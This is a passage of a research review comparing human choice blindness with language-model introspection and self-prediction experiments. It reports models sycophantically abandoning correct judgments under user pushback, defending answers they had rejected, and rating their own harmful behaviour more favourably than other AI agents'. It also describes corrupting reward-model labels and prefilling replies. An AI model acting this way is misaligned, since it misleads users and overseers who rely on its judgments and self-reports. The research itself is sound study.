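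McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, had 98 people build pension portfolios of three to six funds, then replaced one fund before asking them to explain the portfolio. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, showed people films of minor crimes and asked them to pick the culprits out of line-ups. Two days later, the participants had to justify their identifications, some of which the researchers had changed. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, swapped pictures of classroom chairs when testing adolescents and plastic toys when testing younger children.

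| Swapped item | Reported at once | Reported when questioned later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards, Johansson and colleagues | 13% | 26%, including those reported at once |
| Pension funds, McLaughlin and Somerville | about 25% | 29–37%, including those reported at once |
| Suspects, Sagana and colleagues | 19% | 61%, including those reported at once |
| Chairs, ages 11–16, Sauerland and colleagues | 10% | 56% |
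| Toys, ages 7–10, Sauerland and colleagues | 51–63% | 53–73% |

The children objected far more often than the adolescents, but age may not be the reason. The children handled real toys and talked to an experimenter, while the adolescents saw one swap on a screen and had to write down any complaint. Telling the adolescents that their headmaster would use their choices to refurnish the school made no difference. Stronger opinions may help people notice a swap, though. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people in a 2012 survey of moral attitudes detected 33% to 50% of the answers that researchers had reversed.

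The number of swaps people report can depend more on when they are asked than on the material. Adolescents reported over five times as many swaps on a later questionnaire as they had during the task. But some of these late reports may be guesses, because the questionnaire told them that some participants had received altered choices and asked whether they thought they were in that group. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues tested 32 people in Singapore with faces on a screen. Twelve of them objected during the task. Another twelve mentioned the swaps when asked about problems with the task, and 26 said they must have been in the group with altered choices after hearing that there was one. Taya and colleagues treat the later figures as an upper limit because they can't separate real detections from guesses.

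Forgetting doesn't explain all missed swaps. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers then changed three of each person's ratings by three points and asked for reasons. People objected to 40.5% of the changes. Later, when told that some ratings were false, they recalled their original rating exactly for 52% of the changes they had caught and 43% of those they had let pass, a difference that could easily be chance. They hardly ever gave the false rating as their own. Some may have judged the face again instead of remembering their rating, but either way they had access to something close to their first opinion and hadn't used it to challenge the false one.

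### Coming to prefer the rejected option

Accepting a swap can affect what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people, then showed them the same pairs again without swaps. When people had received the face they chose, they picked it again 93% of the time, compared with 57% after a swap. When they hadn't reported the swap, the figure was 44%, so in most of those cases they picked the face they had first rejected.

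The 44% probably exaggerates the effect, because people with little preference between the faces are likely to miss swaps and might have changed their minds anyway. The drop from 93% to 57% doesn't have this problem because it includes every swap. Johansson and colleagues also checked whether people just grew fond of a face they had looked at for longer. They showed 20 people the rejected face for ten seconds, without pretending that it was their choice. These people later stuck with their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for 20 people who had been tricked. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it suggests that believing they had chosen a face shifted people's preferences more than just seeing it did.

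The change may not last. Taya and colleagues had people rate each face separately after making their choices. On average, people still rated the face they had chosen above the one they had rejected, but the gap was about half as large after a swap as it was for choices they had not been asked to explain. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, the gap was the same in both cases.

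### Noticing without saying so

All these detection rates depend on what people say, so someone who notices a swap but keeps quiet (covert detection) wrongly counts as blind. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to find out how often this happens.

In the first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer screen, for 30 pairs with eight swaps. When they had to explain a choice, they first spent five seconds looking at the picture they had supposedly chosen. At the end, the researchers told them about the swaps, gave them a sheet showing all 30 pairs, and asked them to mark the ones they thought had been swapped.

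People objected immediately to 56.4% of the swaps, and on the sheet they correctly marked 83.3% of those they had let pass. On average, each person wrongly marked less than one pair, so they weren't marking everything. The ten people who had never objected marked an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps, about as many as everyone else.

Nine of those ten said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People who had objected to only some of the swaps often said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made a mistake. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for the choice anyway. Eight of the ten silent people said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. If they knew it wasn't their choice, they were playing along rather than confabulating, though their explanations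 would have looked like confabulation in a transcript.

The second experiment tested 23 people with black-and-white photographs of women's faces, which most earlier studies had also used. People objected to 59.8% of the swaps but marked only 29.4% of the others on the sheet. They may really have missed the rest, or they may have been unable to say at the end which faces had been wrong, because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Poor memory must be at least part of the explanation, because they also failed to mark almost half of the swaps they had objected to out loud. They also wrongly marked about two pairs each, so some of their correct marks were probably lucky.

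The sheet has another weakness, which Grassi and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who missed a swap at the time might work it out on seeing the pair again, because they prefer one picture but remember explaining the other. The researchers therefore also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, during the five seconds before they spoke. In both experiments, pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for real choices, and the response was about as large when people stayed silent as when they objected. Pupil size alone distinguished swapped pictures from real choices 65.5% of the time in the first experiment and 60.8% in the second, but it didn't help predict who would object.

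This is good evidence that many silent people had registered the swap before anyone questioned them. It is much weaker evidence about swaps that people neither reported nor marked. The first experiment yielded usable pupil recordings for only 16 of these, from 11 people, and the pupils weren't clearly wider than normal. With faces, the pupils were clearly wider. The people shown faces may have noticed the swap and later forgotten it, or their bodies may have reacted to a mismatch that they never became aware of. Pupil size can't distinguish these two possibilities. In 2023, Pärnamets and colleagues also found wider pupils on unreported swaps, but they attributed this to mental effort and concluded that people were unaware of the swap. A decade earlier, Johansson and colleagues had argued that unpublished recordings strongly supported real blindness, because pupils widened only on detected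 swaps. The later recordings weaken that argument considerably.

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence conclusive and say that it casts doubt on choice blindness in general. The case for covert detection is strong for colour photographs on a screen. But eight swaps and a five-second look make noticing easier, and people objected more as the swaps went on. Only 10 of the 41 objected to the first swap, although 31 later marked it. The card trick also gives people more reason to doubt themselves, because a card doesn't normally change after someone points to it. Some people in the 2005 experiment may have concluded that they had misremembered, which is different from both noticing nothing and noticing the swap but keeping quiet. The 87% of swaps that drew no objection in that experiment is best read as an upper limit on blindness.

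Politeness may explain less of the failure to report swaps than one would expect. Sauerland and colleagues gave adolescents a questionnaire that measures the need for approval, and found no link between their scores and how often they reported the swap. This is evidence against the idea that participants stayed quiet to please the experimenter, but they could still have stayed quiet because they assumed the wrong picture was part of the task.

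People may also catch more swaps when someone helps them think back to their choice. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. Nisbett and Wilson had written that nobody had tried coaching people in introspection, and this experiment came close to doing so. But it tests whether people know what they chose, not whether the reasons they give are right. The interview may have worked by fixing the chosen face in memory, and if so, the result would be little evidence that people have access to the causes of their choices.

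### Annotators who defend the wrong answer

Companies train chatbots partly on choices that people, called annotators, make between pairs of answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wu recruited 50 people online as annotators. Each compared 20 pairs of answers, and for four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as their selection. Wu then asked for a written justification.

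The annotators raised no objection to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One annotator, choosing between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, picked the one about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the sun and moon. The annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

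Few of the justifications were such clear confabulations. Wu had language models sort them by content and then checked the results by hand. In 21% of the swaps, the annotator cited something found only in the substituted answer. In 34.5% the annotator described the answer they had originally chosen, and in 35.5% the comments were too vague to match to either answer. Similarly, in McLaughlin and Somerville's earlier study of pension choices, 62% of the explanations given after unreported swaps described the fund people had originally picked. People who described their original choice may have been answering from memory without looking closely at the screen, or they may have noticed the swap and defended their real choice. Some of Wu's annotators did notice, since nine who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire at the end.

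Wu argues that for training it doesn't matter whether annotators miss a swap or notice it and keep quiet, because the company receives the same label either way. But in ordinary annotation work nobody swaps the answer, and the annotator's first choice is the label. Accepting a swapped answer later didn't change these annotators' first choices, so 91% isn't an estimate of how many training labels are wrong. The result does suggest that a written justification is a poor check on a label, because an annotator may write one just as readily for the answer she rejected. Wu's more direct evidence about the labels is that the annotators agreed with the choices already recorded in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

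### What swapped labels do to training

Wu corrupted the data used to train reward models to find out how much damage wrong labels would do. A reward model scores each answer, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers and a record of which one a person chose. If answer A scores m points more than answer B, a difference called the margin, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−m). Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

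Wu swapped the labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs and trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and one with 2 billion. The small model's average margin fell by half when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the large model's fell by half when 33% were wrong. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, fell much more slowly. With 10% of the labels swapped, the small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

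This follows largely from the formula. If 80% of people prefer A, the margin is 1.39. Randomly swapping 30% of the labels lowers the share favoring A to 62% and the margin to 0.49. A still scores higher, so a test that only checks which answer wins will miss the swaps. In this example, the margin halves when 22% of the labels are swapped, which lies between Wu's two results.

Random mistakes therefore do less harm than they might seem to, but people don't make mistakes at random. They are more likely to accept a swap when they had little preference. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal became almost useless, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

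Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, and judged the picks with an undamaged model. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, even though the damaged model scored them higher as the number of answers grew. Wu presents this as harm that standard tests can't detect. That is fair at low rates of corruption, but with half the labels swapped, accuracy fell to chance, which anyone measuring it would have noticed. Even at 30%, the small model lost 4.5 points of accuracy, about a quarter of its initial lead of about 17 points over chance. Wu chose all of these corruption rates, so they don't show how often annotators make mistakes.

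### Telling a model it chose the other answer

Developers also use language models in place of human annotators, and Wu tested whether the models are harder to fool than people. Fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, compared 200 pairs of answers and gave reasons. Wu then praised each model for preferring the answer it had in fact rejected and asked it to say more. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. All fifteen are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

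In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had called answer A unhelpful and repetitive and chosen B because it at least moved towards a solution. When told that it had preferred A, the model praised A as focused and clear and described B as a confusing tangent. This resembles a person defending the wrong photograph in a choice blindness experiment, but that person has to remember what she chose, while the model's first reply, including its choice and reasons, was still in its context. The nine models' near-perfect scores therefore don't show that they remember their choices, since anyone reading the same transcript could have made the same correction.

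To make reading the first reply less helpful, Wu removed its reasons and left only the choice. DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false attribution rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that models match text rather than monitor themselves. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, while six still caught nearly every false attribution and one moved in the opposite direction. DeepSeek-R1's choice was also still in the conversation, so the result shows that it relied on its written reasons to resist the false claim, not that it had lost track of its choice.

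In a third condition, the user correctly stated what the model had chosen, but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models (a coding error spoiled this condition for the other two). Researchers call this tendency to give in to a user sycophancy. It isn't choice blindness, because nobody misled the models about their choice, and a person may reasonably change her mind when someone disagrees. But it makes the calm condition harder to interpret, because a model that abandons its choice when a user objects may also accept a false statement about that choice to avoid contradicting the user.

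Experiments on models also need to separate failing to notice a swapped answer from noticing it and not saying so. Grassi and colleagues did this with people by asking them afterwards which choices were wrong. A researcher can similarly ask a model which answer it gave in its first reply. To keep the first question from influencing the second, the researcher can run two copies of the conversation from the same point, asking one to justify the false choice and the other to name the real one. If the second copy answers correctly, the information was available, and the first copy either failed to use it or was complying with the request. Wu's published conditions don't include this test.

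### Putting words in a model's mouth

A closer equivalent of the card trick is to write part of a model's reply and let the model continue as if the words were its own, which researchers call prefilling. If the experimenter inserts answer A when the model would have chosen B, the model can't detect the swap by rereading the text. It could compare the answers again and see that B is better, but so could an outsider. The model's only possible advantage is its activations from before the inserted answer, which may reflect what it was about to say.

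Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" was designed to test for this. The model disowned the word, but accepted it when Lindsey planted a matching pattern in its earlier activations. A pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect. The evidence comes from these comparisons, because any reader can see that "bread" doesn't belong there, and so disowning it means little by itself.

This is better evidence of access to an earlier state than anything in Wu's experiment. But Lindsey's experiment also produced a kind of false memory, in which the model claimed to have meant a word that the experimenter had written. A person who accepts the wrong photograph makes a similar mistake for a different reason. Her original preference is intact and she fails to act on it, whereas Lindsey altered the state the model would have needed to consult. The model's check seems to compare the word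 with what the model was about to say, so an experimenter can defeat it by changing both.

Models can also show something like the shift in preference that follows a swap. In 2025 Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked for its opinion of him. Its ratings moved toward the essay's position, and they moved much more when the instructions appeared to let the model choose which essay to write, as happens with people. Lehr and colleagues describe this as a functional analogue of human selfhood.

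The first result needs no such explanation. The essay was in the context when the model gave its ratings, and a model trained to continue text will tend to produce an opinion that fits the preceding text. The effect of choice is more interesting, because the model wrote a similar essay either way. But the offer of a choice was in the context too, and people in the model's training data usually stand by what they freely chose to write. To test whether authorship matters, researchers could show the model the same instructions and essay, presented as another writer's work, and ask what that writer now thinks of Putin. If the predicted ratings shift by as much as the model's own did, knowledge of how people behave would be enough to explain the result.

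## Comparisons between a self-description and an outsider's guess

The observers' guesses in Nisbett and Wilson's work mostly matched the subjects' own explanations, which suggested that people explain their choices much as a stranger would. But those subjects were often wrong, so the comparison revealed little about people who describe themselves accurately. In 2025 the psychologist Adam Morris and his colleagues found a task on which people often describe themselves accurately, and more accurately than observers do. Morris also worked on a version of the task for language models. The two studies are the closest matched pair of human and machine experiments on self-knowledge, though they use very different outsiders.

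### Choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report on it. Afterwards people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. Another group chose between real films, using a table of ratings for plot, dialogue and so on, and then had to watch the trailer for one of their picks.

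The researchers used each person's 100 choices to estimate how much weight they had actually given each attribute. Older studies had assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results. But some people base their choice on a single attribute. Others give equal weight to everything they care about, or note which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Only 40% of people used none of these shortcuts, so the older assumption could have made accurate reports look wrong.

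The correlation between each person's nine reported weights and the nine estimated ones averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. About half the people in the home studies had relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving such people out lowered the three averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People knew less about which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% reported them correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

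These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the home experiment to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three guessed as high as 0.80, and senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. The group's predictions about the shortcuts, however, were almost exactly right.

A high correlation doesn't prove introspection, because someone could think back over her choices and draw the conclusions a stranger would. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each observer in a new group all of one earlier participant's choices, and paid observers more the better they identified that participant's weights. The original participants had received no such bonus, but their correlations were still higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers' correlations were therefore about 0.63 and 0.32, so a stranger could work out much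 of what people knew about their choices between homes, and rather less about films.

This is an advantage over other people but not over every possible outsider. The researchers estimated the true weights from the same choices the observers saw, so an outsider who ran the same statistical analysis would get exactly the same weights. People evidently knew what they had cared about without that analysis.

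Participants may have known what influenced their choices from earlier experience. A woman who has turned down small flats before can report that size matters to her without having observed its effect during the experiment. Morris and colleagues found two pieces of evidence against this explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person whose choices they saw. The researchers acknowledge that neither finding rules the explanation out.

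The task also made self-knowledge easier by naming every attribute, whereas the shoppers in the stocking experiment would have had to discover for themselves that position mattered. Someone could know exactly how much she cares about a kitchen and not know that the layout of the table affected her choice. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues to change how people choose, then testing whether they can report the change.

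*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* reports five experiments with 2,191 people that compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with what their choices revealed. People's reports were more accurate than observers' inferences. When the researchers shifted people's social preferences, the reports shifted too, which a fixed belief about oneself could not explain. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to distort their reports of how much they cared about others.

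### Random preferences for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted the task for two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They made up preferences for 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing which condo to buy. Each character's preferences consisted of five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 50 of each character's choices, showing which option the character would pick but not the weights.

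A character picks the option with the higher score, which is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled by the range of possible values. In one of the experiment's questions, the spy Jason Bourne chooses between two central vacuum systems. The table works through his choice with made-up ranges and weights.

| Attribute | System A | System B | Range | A minus B, as a share of the range | Weight | Weight × difference |
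|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 400–1,000 | −0.55 | 60 | −33 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 50–80 | 0.10 | −80 | −8 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 2–7 | 0.40 | 10 | 4 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 25–60 | 0.40 | 50 | 20 |
| Filtration (%) | 97 | 95 | 90–100 | 0.20 | −30 | −6 |

The last column adds up to −23, so Bourne picks system B. If he had used the single-attribute shortcut and cared only about hose reach, he would have picked A. His negative weight on filtration means he prefers a vacuum cleaner that filters badly. Random weights produce many odd preferences like this, so a model can't describe these characters well by relying on common sense.

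One choice is weak evidence of the weights, because many other sets of weights would also favour B. The researchers had each model make 50 new choices for each character and used them to estimate the weights it had learned. The estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned most of what they could from the examples.

In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models pairs of options and asked for the five weights but not for a choice, so the models couldn't infer their weights from choices in the same conversation. Their reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested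 them on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

This training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled. For 100 new characters, the models had to rely on existing assumptions, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But this test did not compare the models' reports with an outsider's guesses. Another model might have similar assumptions about Valjean's tastes, and could then describe GPT-4o's weights without any information about GPT-4o.

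Plunkett and colleagues point out that their trained models came close to the 0.80 that people had reached. This comparison is rough because the two experiments differ.

| | People choosing homes or films | Models choosing for characters |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Their own | Random ones instilled by training, then native ones |
| Attributes | Nine | Five |
| Correlation | One for each person, then averaged | One across all the characters |
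| Outsider | A paid stranger who saw all the choices | The same model before it learned the preferences |
| Outsider's score | About 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films | 0.10 and −0.01 |

The choice of outsider matters most. The strangers had 100 choices to learn from, while the original models had none. The original models' low scores show that common sense wasn't enough to estimate the weights, but they don't show that GPT-4o knew more than an outsider could have learned from the same evidence. To match the human study more closely, researchers could show another model Macbeth's choices and ask it to estimate his weights. Plunkett and colleagues didn't do this, and they take no position on whether their models were introspecting.

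### One model predicting another

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did give the outsider the same evidence. They count a model as knowing a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with access to the first model's training data does not. This definition does not specify how the model gets the answer and only excludes facts that an outsider could have worked out from the data.

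The researchers asked models to predict details of their own answers without writing out any reasoning. For example, if a model would continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and was asked for the second character of its answer, the correct reply was "u". They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of this kind about its own behaviour, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples about Llama. On kinds of prompt that neither had trained on, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

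Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in skill at the task can't explain the results. A lack of training doesn't explain them either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point when it predicted itself.

The self-trained models also learned to predict how their answers would vary, although their training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter will be "a" 70% of the time. Llama became much better at predicting such percentages after training on its own behaviour. On one task, its average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour.

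Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o version that had learned to predict itself by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning included no new questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The advantage didn't extend to predictions more useful than the second letter of a model's answer, which, as the researchers say, anyone can find by running the model. Models were no better at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, than if they had always guessed the most common answer. They could often predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but so could an outsider. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly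 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

### Twins and near relatives

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and this could explain Binder's result without introspection. Suppose Llama predicts every model's behavior by assuming that the model behaves like Llama. Its predictions will then be more accurate for models that are similar to it, and most accurate for itself.

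Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and measured how similar the models were to each other. Some differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

The researchers compared what a model says about grammar with the probabilities it gives to sentences. Take the pair "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model's direct preference for the first sentence, S₁, over the second, S₂, is

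log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

If the model assigns the first sentence ten times the probability of the second, the difference between their natural log probabilities is about 2.3. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow a similar model's probabilities.

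The 21 models showed no such pattern. They judged grammar well by both methods, but the two sets of preferences never correlated above 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But once the researchers allowed for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected. They found the same result when models chose between two words to continue a text, including nonsense texts with no right answer.

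The near twins are a weaker test than the unrelated models, because their probabilities are so similar that even a perfectly introspective model would describe its twin almost as well as itself. A model that used its own probabilities should describe itself much better than it describes an unrelated model, but the difference in correlation was only about 0.03. However, none of these models had been trained to describe themselves, and Binder's models predicted themselves poorly until they were fine-tuned. Song and colleagues also accept that larger commercial models might do better on their grammar test.

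Lindsey thinks a model predicts itself better than an outsider does, because it has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned. He doesn't think this shows that the model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

A later experiment gives a better idea of how similarity could help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a network:

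- What does a certain pattern in its activations represent?
- If we replace some of its activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", will its answer change, and to what?
- If we remove a hint from the prompt, will its answer change, and to what?

For the second and third questions, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain itself and Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen. For replaced activations, Qwen got the whole answer right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama. For hints, Qwen was right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. Without training, Qwen was right 5% of the time for replaced activations and 9% for hints.

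For the first question, the researchers fed the pattern directly into the model that had to explain it. If the pattern was active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names". The outsider therefore had the same internal information as the model it was explaining. On the task of describing complete activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 50 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 21, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 13. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 49. The 70B model's score also rose to 34 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the smaller model's activations into the 70B model's format.

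These scores suggest that the models had an advantage because their internal codes were similar. Llama-3-8B, a different model, could interpret Llama-3.1-8B's activations as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself could. Li and colleagues still call this privileged access. It has a practical benefit, because a model needs fewer examples to learn to describe its own activations. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, and Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own.

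### What should count as introspection?

Whether such results show introspection depends on the definition. Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition requires only that a model report an internal state accurately and that the state help cause the report. Song and colleagues defend a stricter definition, which also requires an advantage over outsiders. The two teams disagree about whether a model introspects when it reports its sampling temperature.

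When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini directly to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. It did better when it first had to write a sentence about elephants. At a low setting, it stated that elephants are the largest land animals and called its temperature low. At a high setting, it described "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and called its temperature high. The setting affected the sentence, and the model used the sentence to reach its answer.

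Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection partly because people may know their own minds in a similar way. Some philosophers hold that we understand ourselves by applying the same theories we apply to others. A model could also reason in a hidden monologue, which would make the process look more like human reflection.

Song and colleagues object that this misses the practical reason for wanting models to introspect, which is that their self-reports could give us information about them that is harder to get from outside. If a model works out its temperature by rereading a sentence, we could give the sentence to another model instead. Hiding the reasoning wouldn't change this, since the other model could go through the same steps.

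In one experiment, models that had just written a sentence judged its sampling temperature no better than outsiders did. Models also did no better on their own sentences when the prompt didn't say who had written them. This is good evidence that they weren't using inside information in this task, even if the definition of introspection is unsettled.

Temperature, however, is an unusual internal state because it affects how the software picks a word after the network has finished calculating the probabilities, so the activations don't directly contain it. A model could still infer a high temperature if it had produced many words to which it assigned low probabilities. An outsider with different expectations would find this harder, so the test did give models a possible advantage. But their failure to use it is weak evidence about whether they can report states that the network does compute.

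### Asking about AI in general

The outsider doesn't have to know anything about the particular model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior, and then asked them about "capable AI agents in general". If the general answer predicts the model's behavior just as accurately, the model may be describing a typical AI assistant in both cases.

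They studied nine models and ran three of them both with and without written reasoning. The nine evaluations covered behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and giving in to users. Each evaluation had many conditions. In one, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, and each condition was a different academic subject. The main score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

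Models given only a description of the situation scored 0.04 when they predicted their own behaviour and 0.16 when they answered for AI agents in general. When they were also given the exact test questions, the scores rose to 0.24 and 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour better, at 0.35. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, and made the same prediction about a capable AI assistant.

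This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because no model would have anything distinctive to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to each model. In tests of ability it was only about 4%, since the same subjects tend to be hard for different models. In tests of whether agents follow policies it was as high as 97%, and the models still predicted their own behavior poorly. But behavior in these policy tests is also hard to predict because the interactions are long and the models saw only the beginning of each one.

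The researchers also showed models their own records from other conditions. This raised their self-prediction score to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records. The models could evidently learn from these records, but being the subject of them didn't help with interpreting them. More capable models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were better at predicting how AI assistants behave but no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

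The only consistent effect of asking about the model itself was a more flattering answer. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. People in the motive study also distorted their reports when their self-image was at stake, but their reports, unlike the models', were still more accurate than an observer's guess.

Other comparisons across models give conflicting results. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain themselves had no consistent advantage over models trained to explain others. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether the behaviour was its own. *Me, Myself, and π* reports that leading models have privileged access without special training, although the ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks. The survey *Understanding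 AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence on both sides.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares a model's explanation of its answer with one from an unrelated model that gave the same answer. Other models used one explanation or the other to predict what the first model would do in further cases. The first model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the substitute came from a stronger model.

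This is evidence that a model's explanations contain information about that model, but the information may not come from introspection. A model that gives cautious answers will tend to write cautious explanations too, so a reader could use an explanation's tone to predict the next answer, even if the stated reason played no part in the first one. To test this, researchers could give readers an explanation the same model wrote for an unrelated question and measure how much of the predictive advantage remains.

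### How a model might beat an outsider

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models simulated themselves. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model would first work out the answer internally and then pick out the letter. This would explain why it could predict a single word but not a film review, which it would have to compose in full before replying. An outsider would be at a disadvantage because it can't run the other model's network. But self-simulation only tells a model what it would do, not why. Similarly, a person who imagines a menu and finds that she would order the soup may not know why she wants it.

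Self-simulation is a less likely explanation of Plunkett's results. A weight describes a pattern across many choices, so a model would have to simulate several choices and compare the outcomes before replying. A stored self-description seems more plausible. When GPT-4o learned to choose condos as Macbeth would, the same training may have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes. It could then recall that description without examining how it makes the choice, much as someone can say she is a morning person without checking how she feels.

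In Binder's experiment, the model's predictions changed along with its behaviour, which is some evidence against a fixed self-description. But the researchers changed the behaviour by further fine-tuning, which could have updated a stored description too. The model could also have made its predictions by simulating its new behaviour.

The third possibility is that the model inspects the state that is producing its answer. This is closest to what people usually mean by introspection, but none of these comparisons establishes it. To do so, researchers would have to change only the current state and find a matching change in the report. The human studies have a similar gap. Morris's participants might have observed their own decisions or remembered what they usually care about, and either would give them an advantage over a stranger.

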